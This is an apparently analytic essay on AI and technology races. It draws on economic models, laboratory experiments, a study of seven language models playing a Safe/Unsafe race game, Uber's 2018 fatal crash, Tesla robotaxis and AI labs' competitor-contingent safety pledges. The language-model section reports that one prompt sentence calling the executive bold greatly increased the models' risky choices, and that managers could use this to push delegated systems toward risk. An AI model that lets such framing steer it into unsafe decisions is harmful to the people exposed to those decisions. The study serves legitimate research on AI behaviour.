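Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of the rush to develop AI comes from the prize and how much from danger that falls on others. In the model, three identical labs are developing AI that can surpass human scientists. If they race, they get there in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, figures taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

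Gan measures danger as a running total, in which a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to about 139 points. At racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the total by 8.3 points. The labs discount the future by 0.25% a month, so a lab that bore all the danger it created, and had no prize to win, would accept a month's delay that reduced the total by more than 0.25 points. A lab that counts only its third of the danger would need a reduction of more than 0.75 points. The actual reduction is 11 times that, so the labs' failure to count all the danger cannot explain the speed on its own, and the prize for arriving first must explain the rest.

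However, Gan assumes that the labs put half their computing power into research and then sets the pull of the prize to match. The calculation therefore shows how strong that pull would have to be to produce this split, not how strong it is. Because the three labs are identical, it also can't show whether a lab that fell behind would behave differently from the others.

### Liability and minimum oversight

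A law that made firms pay for the harm they cause would remove the gain from passing costs to others. In the review example, a firm that had to pay for at least two-thirds of the damage would no longer stop reviewing just to raise its average. Gan's figures suggest that, in the scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe, making each lab bear all the danger it adds would close more than 60% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, even with the prize for speed in place. Removing the prize instead would close more than 90%. The two shares add up to more than 100% because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger also gives the prize three times as much weight relative to that danger.

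Courts could not make a lab bear all that danger, because a firm cannot pay damages larger than what it owns and nobody could collect after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts. Liability is also weakest against a desperate laggard. In the review example, a laggard that must beat 15 still succeeds in 67% of months without review, however large the damages in the other months. If it would go bankrupt after losing anyway, the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to be careful.

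Bank regulators deal with the same problem by making owners keep capital at stake and by stepping in before it runs out. A similar rule for AI could require a firm to hold insurance or capital before it lets a system act without human approval. Insurers would then have a reason to ask how often the firm checks the system's work. For a shared disaster too large for any insurer to cover, only rules that apply before the system acts can help.

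A minimum standard for oversight would stop a laggard from gaining by dropping its checks, and stop a leader from copying the laggard. In the earlier example with a head start of 5, the laggard wins 67% of the time if it alone stops reviewing, and 2% if both must review. Laggards therefore have good reason to oppose a strict standard, and leaders to support one. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the firms already in front.

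Still, many firms might prefer a common rule to acting alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can credibly promise to go slowly, its rivals slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Gan's result is less encouraging, because the other labs slow only part of the way and the industry gets only part of the benefit of a rule binding everyone.

Standards can also fail to address the main cause of danger. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race because each lab gains as much from speed as before. Requiring every lab to put 25% of its computing power into safety, up from 5%, would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, still far above the 4% under the common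 rule on speed.

Risk compensation is another difficulty. In Stafford and colleagues' example, a standard that cut the risk of a full-strength deployment from 21% to 16% would make matters worse unless it also restricted which versions a state could deploy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that both kinds of rule are harder to enforce between countries, since no government can regulate both sides.

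Secrecy also weakens agreements. In a version of Fudenberg and Koh's model where firms see each other's progress only after a delay, a firm can break an agreement and build a lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint survives only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening it by letting outside evaluators watch companies' internal systems. Armstrong and his co-authors found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, but the teams in their model choose once and cannot respond to what they see.

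### Should anyone help a laggard catch up?

Stafford and colleagues consider what other countries could do about a dangerous gap between two great powers. If the laggard is capable and hostile enough to cut corners, other countries could help it catch up so that it can compete without being reckless. They could also help the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues prefer reducing the enmity between the two powers, which in their model never increases the danger, and they warn against adopting either kind of help as a general rule.

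Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model has the opposite implication for a close race. In the example, narrowing the gap from 0.3 to 0.1 doubled the chance of disaster. The results differ because catching up means different things in the two models. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state that catches up understands the technology better and can use the same abilities more safely. In the older model, it becomes faster without becoming safer, so the leader has to cut more corners to stay ahead.

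Gan considers the extreme case in which every lab immediately publishes its discoveries. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research makes every lab's systems more dangerous, so each bears the full danger of its speed. As a result, the labs slow to the pace of the common rule. But actual open releases come late and leave out some private research, and foreign rivals can use them. A partial release could therefore bring a trailing lab within reach of the leader without removing the prize for getting ahead.

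Helping a follower only with safety seems less risky. Under Gan's assumptions, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at any given capability level to 36% of what it would otherwise be, while a follower learning at half that rate would cut it only to 60%. *Agreements Have a Clock* therefore considers an agreement that commits the follower to the leader's safety research.

Whether this help works depends on whether the laggard is already deploying. With an enmity of 0.3 and a technology that ends the race half the time, the laggard in the simplified model deploys if the risk of disaster is below 15%. Advice that cuts its risk from 18% to 14% would lead it to deploy a technology it had been holding back. With an enmity of 0.6, it would already be deploying at 18%, and the same advice would make the race safer.

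## Experiments in which people and language models race

In Stafford and colleagues' model, the trailing competitor weighs the harm of losing against the harm of a disaster before it deploys anything. People competing for money in laboratory experiments are often less careful, and some gamble even when gambling cannot help them.

### Laboratory contests with a choice of risk

Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, gave 192 Norwegian students 100 units each at the start of every round. A student could bet any part of this on a lottery with a 20% chance of paying four times the bet and otherwise paying nothing. In groups of four, whoever held the most units after the draw won 100 kroner and the others got nothing.

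The best choice is to bet nothing, whatever the others do. If all three rivals bet, a student who bets nothing wins whenever all three lose their bets, which happens 51% of the time. A student who bets more than everyone else wins only when their own lottery pays out, which happens 20% of the time.

Most students bet anyway. The average bet was 17.8 units with one rival and 36.7 with three. It rose to 50.5 when the students could also see how many units the previous winner had finished with. In that version, 93% bet something in the first round. Raising the lottery's payout to ten times the bet hardly changed the average, so the students do not seem to have bet simply to gain more units. Eriksen and Kvaløy suspect that they followed a rule of thumb that winning requires risk.

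Students who had just won a round bet less in the next one. Everyone started each round with 100 units again, so the winners had no lead to protect, and cautious students were more likely to win in the first place. The experiment shows that competition can lead people to take risks even when no one is ahead. Some of the risks that laggards take may come from competing rather than from being behind.

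Two-player contests with a built-in lead test the theory about trailing players more directly. In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) had both players choose at the same time between a safe and a risky strategy. In their model, the right choice depends on the size of the lead and on how closely the two players' risky outcomes are correlated, since a leader can protect the lead by also taking the risk when the correlation is high. Participants mostly chose as the theory predicted. As in Kräkel and colleagues' election experiment, the contest assigned the disadvantage, so it did not result from the trailing player's earlier caution.

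### A race with a safe and an unsafe option

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han study the choice between speed and safety with a two-player game. Each player runs a company in a technology race. In every round, both players choose at the same time between Safe development, which moves their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moves it 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

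The players also earn a little in each round. Safe pays 1 against a Safe rival and 0.6 against an Unsafe one, while Unsafe pays 2.4 and 2 respectively, so Unsafe earns 1.4 more whatever the rival does. At the end, the company in front receives a prize of 100, or each company gets 50 if they tie.

The winner may then suffer a private setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race. The chance of this is the winner's share of Unsafe rounds multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. With a 60% maximum, a winner that played Unsafe in three rounds out of nine faces a 20% risk. The risk is calculated the same way for companies that tie, and losers face none.

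The table uses these payoffs to work out what a player earns on average in a race of nine rounds.

| Own choices | Rival's choices | 10% ceiling | 60% ceiling | 90% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Safe once, then Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
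| Unsafe once, otherwise Safe | Always Safe | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |

If a rival always plays Unsafe, always playing Unsafe beats always playing Safe at every ceiling, though only barely at 90%. A single Unsafe round against a rival that always plays Safe wins the whole prize, worth about 99 even at the highest ceiling, compared with 59 for a tie. Two players who trust each other can do well by staying Safe, but each is tempted to play Unsafe once.

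In the third row, where the ceiling is 90%, the best reply to an Unsafe rival is to fall half a step behind and stay there. The loser then keeps 16.6 for certain, while the winner averages only 11.8 because it usually loses everything.

Unsafe development is also less risky for a laggard than its name suggests. A player who is certain to lose gains 1.4 in every Unsafe round and risks nothing. Under a 60% ceiling, a player who is certain to win adds 6.7 percentage points to its risk with each Unsafe round and so loses about 7 on average. It should therefore protect its lead by playing Safe. Laggards have a reason to play Unsafe however far behind they are, whereas the weightlifters near the bottom of the ranking had little to gain from a bold attempt.

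### What the participants did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Many dropped out before the race, including 87 who ran out of time and 27 who failed a test of the rules. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. The prize was worth £2.

The researchers registered their two main hypotheses before collecting the data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play Safe more often when the ceiling was 90% than when it was 60%, but people chose Unsafe in 56% of rounds in both versions. A separate task measured each person's taste for risk by having them choose among six gambles, which ranged from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. The choice of gamble did not predict how often someone played Unsafe.

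The researchers added the version with a 10% ceiling after seeing how people behaved in the first two. In that version, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than in the other two. But it ran months later, and South Africans made up 69% of its participants, compared with 23% in the 60% version. The difference was no longer significant in regressions that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

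The claim that players who fall behind choose Unsafe more often comes from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns after the fact. Its main support is a regression that predicts each choice from the previous round and from how far ahead or behind the player was. The coefficient on being ahead was −0.296, with a p-value of 0.048, just below the usual cut-off of 0.05. By this estimate, a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time does so about 57% of the time when one step behind.

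The coefficient applies only to rounds after both players chose Safe. After a player chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe, the estimate changes sign, and being further ahead goes with slightly more Unsafe play. In a simpler regression with one effect of position for all situations, leaders were also slightly more likely to play Unsafe, but not significantly so.

The result also depends on including each player's first-round choice. Without it, the coefficient is −0.238 and the p-value is 0.113. Another regression, which allows each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play, gives a coefficient of −0.286 and a p-value of 0.064. These estimates are similar in size, but the evidence is too weak to rule out chance. Fernández Domingos and Han also plot the raw choices, which show that people who were behind chose Unsafe more often than people who were ahead.

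The rival's last move was a stronger predictor. A player who would otherwise have played Unsafe half the time did so about 65% of the time if the rival had just played it. Players may have been responding in kind, as many people do in repeated games where two players can cooperate or cheat. Some of the link may instead come from pairs in which both players took risks throughout. When the regression accounted for such pairs, the effect shrank by more than half and its p-value rose to 0.057.

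The effect of position is hard to test in this game because position depends on the players' own choices. Players get ahead by playing Unsafe, so the leaders include more habitual risk-takers and the laggards more cautious people. Winners played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. This difference between people could hide any tendency for a given person to take more risk after falling behind, so the true effect may be larger than the regression estimate. Giving one player a head start at random would separate the effect of position from differences between people.

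Even a firm result would provide little evidence about shared disasters, because a setback in this game doesn't harm the rival. Unsafe development also isn't a gamble in the narrow sense, since it always moves a company forward faster. The title's claim is therefore based on a modest and statistically fragile pattern among people choosing a faster method that put only their own winnings at risk.

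### Seven language models in the same game

A team that includes both researchers then had seven language models play the game, each racing against copies of itself (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*). Five of the seven are small, inexpensive versions of their developers' models.

Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%, and people averaged 56%.

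To see what drove the choices, Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next move from five facts, including the gap, the rival's last move and the risk ceiling, and measured how much each fact contributed to the predictions. The last column of the table gives the model's accuracy, with Safe and Unsafe moves weighted equally, so chance is 50%.

| Player | Weight of the gap | Weight of the rival's last move | Accuracy of predictions |
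|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14% | 48% | 54% |
| GPT-5-nano | 44% | 4% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 33% | 7% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23% | 15% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13% | 7% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 27% | 34% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4% | 51% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 43% | 100% |

Position appears to affect GPT-5-nano's choices more than those of the other models, but GPT-5-nano played Safe so often that the predictions for it were useless. For most of the others, the gap between the players mattered less than the risk ceiling or the rival's last move. The weights also do not show whether being behind made a model take more risk or less.

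Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time when the ceiling was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Its overall Unsafe rate of 33% suggests that it also played Safe at 60%. Both copies played the same way, so a gap hardly ever opened between them and could not have influenced their choices. The rival's last move has a high weight in the table only because it also reflected the ceiling.

This rule earns the two copies the most money combined. With a 10% ceiling, two players who always play Unsafe average 61.2 each, slightly more than the 59 from always playing Safe. With a 60% ceiling, always playing Safe earns each of them more than twice as much as always playing Unsafe. The participants, who played against strangers, chose Unsafe more than half the time at every ceiling.

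Races with three to five players produced clearer gaps, and Pham and colleagues used them to compare how the two GPT models played when leading and when trailing. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was first or tied for first and 33% when it was last, which is the direction the theory predicts. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe at nearly the same rate in both positions, 84% in front and 87% in last place.

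The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect. The researchers added a sentence describing, at one of six levels, the attitude to risk of the executive running each company. In the five models they tested at every level, Unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the boldest description than with the most cautious. With the bolder descriptions, GPT-5-nano's pattern also reversed. It chose Unsafe 63% of the time when in front and 50% when last, probably because the copies that played Unsafe most often got in front.

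### Letting a model choose the strategy

The models' behaviour matters to the argument about laggards because firms can delegate strategy to AI as well as routine work. A manager might ask an AI system whether to release a product before testing is complete. The models responded little to their position in these races, which suggests that some systems would give a leader and a laggard much the same advice. But managers write the instructions, and a sentence about boldness changed the models' choices far more than being behind did. Managers under pressure to catch up could take more risk by describing their company as one that takes risks, while leaving every later decision to the system.

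Two firms that use the same cautious model could both stay safe, as the copies of Claude Opus 5 did at the higher ceilings. But a rival could easily exploit this restraint. In a nine-round race with a 90% ceiling, a firm that plays Unsafe once against an always-Safe rival averages 99.4, while the rival gets 8.6. A trailing firm that knows what the leader's system will do therefore has a reason to use a different system or overrule its own. The races between identical copies do not show how these models would respond to such an opponent.

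People also played in more varied ways than any single model. Pham and colleagues sorted the players' first five rounds into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the human participants. GPT-5-nano's play fell almost entirely into three of them, and Claude Opus 5's into two. If many firms in an industry rely on one model, they could therefore behave more alike than firms run by people, with most being cautious or most taking risks.

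A model that chooses a strategy also has to track the state of the race. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older open model that was not among the seven. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but correctly identified the current state of a race only 37% of the time and the updated state after a move 22% of the time. Larger and newer models may do much better, but the researchers did not run this test on the seven.

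For a trailing company, such errors could matter more than the model's attitude to risk, because a system that gets its company's position wrong would take or avoid risks at the wrong time. Ordinary software could track the standings. In the test on the Qwen model, supplying the correct arithmetic raised the share of right answers from 52% to 76%.

The same model's average earnings stayed at about 42 when the researchers helped it with arithmetic by showing it the immediate consequences of each choice during a race. Its Unsafe rate rose from 52% to 61%, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance.

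## Firms that trail their rivals

The players in these experiments raced for a single prize. A company in second place usually still has paying customers, so its behaviour is evidence about trailing competitors in a tournament only if its rewards depend on rank.

### Does second place pay?

Many developers sell AI models, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine of them. Customers can send hard questions to the best model and routine ones to a cheaper model. Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud belong to groups that earn a great deal from advertising or online shopping, so they can compete for years without winning. Unlike a hockey team that is a goal down in the last minute, a developer in fifth place therefore has something to lose from a reckless release.

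Rewards that rise steeply towards the top do not by themselves give a trailing firm more reason to gamble than the leader. Suppose, as Fudenberg and Koh do, that profit grows exponentially with a firm's capability. If half a unit more capability multiplies profit by 2.7, half a unit less divides it by 2.7. An even chance of gaining or losing half a unit then raises average profit by 54% for both firms. The trailing firm has more reason to gamble only if the reward jumps at some point it has not reached. That happens when the first firm to reach that point takes the whole market, or when an owner closes any project that is not in the lead.

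Travis Kalanick, who ran the ride-hailing company Uber until mid-2017, saw driverless cars as that kind of contest. Uber pays human drivers, so a rival with driverless taxis could undercut its fares. According to Levine and Somerville, Kalanick has said that Uber's survival depended on developing self-driving cars and that it bothered him to trail Waymo, Google's self-driving spin-off.

CBS News' *Ex-Uber CEO Weaves Tale Of Google Betrayal In Legal Battle* describes texts that came out in Waymo's lawsuit against Uber. In 2016 Kalanick agreed with the engineer Anthony Levandowski that "second place is first looser", and Levandowski proposed to "take all the shortcuts we can find". The case was about trade secrets, so the texts are better evidence of how much the two wanted to win than of how they treated safety.

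Uber gave up building its own driverless cars in 2020 and later offered Waymo's through its app. The company survived, but losing the race ended its driverless-car unit, so the people who ran that unit had more reason than Uber's shareholders to fear coming last.

### From two operators to one

Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, tested its cars on public roads in Tempe, Arizona, with two employees in each. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over, while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017 Uber gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat.

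According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber explained that a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person, and that using one operator per car allowed it to run more test vehicles.

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and discarded its record of her earlier movement each time the classification changed. Uber's engineers had programmed the system to delay hard braking for one second, partly to let the operator take over. They had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference.

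The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to prevent the crash. A second operator could have spotted the danger or reminded the first to watch the road. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

### Was Uber behind, and was that why?

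Uber's self-driving cars were far behind those of its rivals. Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash* relays figures from *The New York Times* on how far each company's cars drove before a person had to intervene. In 2017, Waymo's cars averaged almost 5,600 miles between interventions, and those of General Motors' Cruise more than 1,200. In March 2018, Uber's were falling short of a target of 13 miles. The companies tested on different roads and may not have counted interventions in the same way, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of several hundred times between Uber and Waymo.

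Waymo, the leader, was meanwhile testing cars near Phoenix with no safety driver. Measured by the number of people in the car, it had cut oversight further than its trailing rival.

That comparison is a poor measure of risk, however. Suppose an operator misses one needed intervention in a hundred, and all interventions are equally serious. An Uber car with one operator would then make an uncorrected mistake every 1,300 miles at best, and a Waymo car with nobody aboard every 5,600 miles. If a second operator caught half of the first one's misses, the Uber figure would rise to 2,600 miles, so on these assumptions the Waymo car would still be safer.

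A human monitor also adds less to a more reliable system. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures when automation rarely fails. A leader with a reliable system therefore has a good reason, unrelated to its rank, to remove the monitor, while a laggard with an unreliable system has a good reason to keep it.

Uber's change to one operator looks like the kind of risk the argument predicts, but the accident report does not name a rival as the reason for it. That link comes from Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees in 2018 and read internal documents. Employees described pressure to catch up with competitors and said that using one operator let the unit log more miles without hiring twice as many drivers. Inverse gives the same reason about mileage and hiring. Developers then treated miles driven without human help as a measure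 of progress, and Uber later admitted that some of its measures had created "perverse incentives".

The employees also said the unit's leaders feared that Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would cancel the project. Senior engineers were earning more than $400,000 a year and directors about $1 million. The leaders planned a demonstration ride for Khosrowshahi in about April 2018 and a public one at the end of the year. In November the product team asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride at the public demonstration. Two days later, engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. They gave safety as the reason, since reacting that way to a false alarm could cause a crash.

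A trailing firm that hands riskier decisions to AI resembles a distressed company gambling for resurrection, because managers who expect closure lose little if a risk goes wrong. Being behind matters to these managers mainly because it makes closure likely.

Other accounts of the Uber crash point to causes that have little to do with rank. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) describes record losses and a hands-off regulator. *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* (IEEE Spectrum) reports 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that Robbie Miller, an operations manager, warned executives five days before Herzberg's death that a car was damaged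 "nearly every other day in February".

| Possible reason for using one operator | Evidence for it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Catching up with rivals | Employees' accounts; the huge gap in miles per intervention | No known document ties the change to Waymo or Cruise |
| Saving the unit from closure | Employees' accounts of fear that Khosrowshahi would cancel it | The documents about the demonstration date from November, after the change |
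| Money | Uber's heavy losses | Uber said it wanted more test cars, not a smaller wage bill |
| Bonuses for reaching milestones | Several former and current employees | Uber said that only a few people received them |
| Poor safety culture | No safety division or formal safety plan; ignored warnings | Explains carelessness at a firm in any position |
| Weak regulation | Arizona collected no safety information from developers | Waymo tested in the same state |

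The best-documented motive is the wish for more test miles, which a leading firm would also have. Being behind rivals probably strengthened that wish, but the evidence is employees' recollections after a death that many of them blamed on their managers.

Uber later became more careful even as it fell further behind, contrary to the simplest version of the argument. It stopped testing on public roads for nine months while its rivals carried on. When it returned in December 2018, it put two people in every car again, monitored the driver's attention in real time and kept to 25 miles an hour on a one-mile loop. It took more care because the losses had started to fall on it. After the accident, another failure would have harmed Uber much more, and the company needed permission from Pennsylvania to resume.

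### Tesla's empty seats

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in 2025 with an employee in each car to watch the driving. In *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, Bonk (2026) describes progress as slow but reports that the fleet appeared to be running without these employees by August 2026.

Tesla was still well behind Waymo, with one million unsupervised miles to Waymo's lead of 200 million, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. For one week in the autumn, Tesla's cars covered more miles than Waymo's in Austin, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, called it no contest. But Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, notes that Waymo drives seven times as many miles each week across the country. Because a company can choose a ranking in which it comes first, outsiders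 have more trouble telling who feels behind.

Tesla's removal of the monitors fits the argument less well than Uber's change does. Waymo had done the same years earlier, so Tesla was following the leader's method. Every robotaxi company also has a reason to remove monitors, because a robotaxi with a paid employee inside saves little money over an ordinary taxi. Better software, Texas's rules and Musk's long-standing promises of driverless cars could also explain the timing. The most helpful evidence would be how often Tesla's monitors had to step in shortly before they left the cars, compared with the same figure for Waymo.

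In July 2026, Tesla reported more than 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with no "notable" incident (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). A fleet that averaged one such incident every 127,000 miles would still have a 5% chance of driving 380,000 miles without one. Roughly one person dies on American roads for every 80 million miles driven, so even a million miles without a death would be almost no evidence of whether a robotaxi is more or less deadly than a human driver.

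A company with 200 million miles of driving can start to learn about rare failures. A rival with fewer miles knows less about them, so it takes a larger risk when it removes its monitors, even if its cars are just as good and it has no wish to gamble.

The crash record so far is ambiguous. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, writes that Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, was in eight crashes in the two months after its launch. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four happened on driverless trips, at about 8 km/h or less. Both crashes with reported injuries happened in faster trials with a test driver aboard, so they are not evidence that removing the driver caused harm. Motorhead (2026), a critical commentator, argues from federal data in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*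 that robotaxi crashes have grown faster than miles driven. Early totals this small can vary widely by chance.

### Safety grades of leading and trailing AI developers

The index can be used to compare nine AI developers. Seven outside experts graded each company on 37 indicators, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers. A score of 4.0 corresponds to an A.

| Company | Score | Grade, summer 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 | Answered the survey |
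|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | No |

The three companies with the strongest public models have the three best scores, averaging 2.3 against 0.75 for the rest. The argument about laggards predicts this pattern, but several other factors could also produce it. The leaders have more money and staff to write safety reports, and they face more scrutiny. The experts also relied partly on a questionnaire, and the five companies that answered it have the five highest scores, so some of the ranking may reflect willingness to share information.

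Changes over time are a better test, and the results are mixed. Meta and xAI are both American companies trailing the same three leaders. Between the two editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh, so trailing cannot explain both movements. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team or a procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. Meta had published a more detailed safety framework. Differences in management seem a more likely cause than rank, although a US state law or European rules may have pushed some companies to publish more.

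The effect of regulation is clearer in China. The Future of Life Institute attributes the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely to Chinese regulation, since neither company has published a safety framework. Both scored higher than Meta on preventing current harms, such as violations of users' privacy.

The index also criticizes the leading companies on points that bear directly on delegation. The reviewers want OpenAI to assess the risks of using a new model internally before staff use it widely, and to stop its executives from overriding its safety advisers. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without top management's agreement. The leading companies have the strongest systems to delegate to, so a modest lapse at one of them may matter more than a large one at a company with weaker models.

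Leaders have also changed their rules on military work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses of their models, but between 2024 and 2026 they gradually joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence partnerships. The leaders may have been matching what laggards were willing to do, but government money and political pressure would have pushed them in the same direction.

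### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies have written their rivals into their safety rules, which makes the effect of competition unusually easy to see.

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when it will hold back a dangerous model. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

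Anthropic's promise to delay closely resembles the argument about laggards, because it has the company be more cautious when it is ahead than when it is not. But it goes further than the argument. The promise applies only when the company has a significant lead, so it lapses for a narrow leader as well as for a laggard. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has such a lead, without full knowledge of what its rivals have built.

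Even a company that takes great care over its own models could adopt the clause. If the danger comes mainly from the world's most advanced system, a pause by a company that is not in front removes little of it. The problem is that every developer without a clear lead can reason this way at the same time.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer, whether ahead of OpenAI or behind it, releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

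A trailing company could trigger this clause even if OpenAI had not fallen behind. If that company released a model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own, and a third company with a similar clause could then respond to OpenAI. The requirement to stay above the rival's level slows the decline in safeguards but sets no fixed minimum, since the rival's level can be very low. Similarly, in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a leader cuts its safety because a close rival would otherwise overtake it.

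The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approach a danger threshold, some citing competitors. Three of the four are leaders, but several trailing companies had no published framework, so counting weakened or dropped pledges would make them look more committed than they are.

The leaders had reasons besides rivalry to loosen their rules. Their models were approaching the danger lines, so a pause was no longer hypothetical and would be expensive. No law required them to keep the pledges. Max Tegmark, who founded the institute, told Axios that the companies had held up regulation for years and so created the race they complain about.

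Companies that showed restraint did not always fall behind. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude, and hours later OpenAI, also a leading AI company, announced its own deal for classified networks. Anthropic's app then rose to the top of Apple's download chart, so the company gained many customers after losing one.

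### Calls to slow down together

In 2026 the leading companies began to say they might slow down if others did. By the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. No company offered to go first, and each proposal depended on several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

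In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon supported the idea. They also mention an open letter in which over 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to support international work on the tools a slowdown would need.

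Tournament theory offers one reason for leaders to like a general slowdown. It keeps the competitors in the same order, so leaders welcome it for the same reason a hockey team that is a goal up is happy for the clock to run.

Musk's support is the clearest case of a trailing company agreeing to a slowdown, which such companies might be expected to oppose. Agreeing can be in their interest, because a slowdown that binds only the most advanced systems would let them catch up, and even a slowdown for everyone would give them time to find money or customers. Agreeing also had little downside while no company had to act. xAI's support for pacing came only months after its safety grade had fallen to an F. Fudenberg and Koh's short list of supporters includes nobody from Meta, Mistral or the Chinese developers, but they do not present it as complete, so absence from it does not show opposition.

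A binding proposal with a date, inspections and a limit on computing power would better test the attitude of trailing companies. A company that wanted to gamble would resist the limit or the inspections, whatever it had said about the principle.

### Which companies adopt AI

AI developers and car companies are a small part of the economy. Among ordinary firms, official American surveys suggest that struggling businesses use AI less than others do. If falling behind pushed firms towards AI, they would use it more.

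In *AI Adoption in America* (2024), McElheran and colleagues used a 2018 Census Bureau survey of 850,000 firms. Fewer than 6% of the firms used any of five AI-related technologies, such as machine learning and machine vision, but most very large firms used at least one. Among young firms, AI was more common in those with venture capital, recent innovations and plans to grow.

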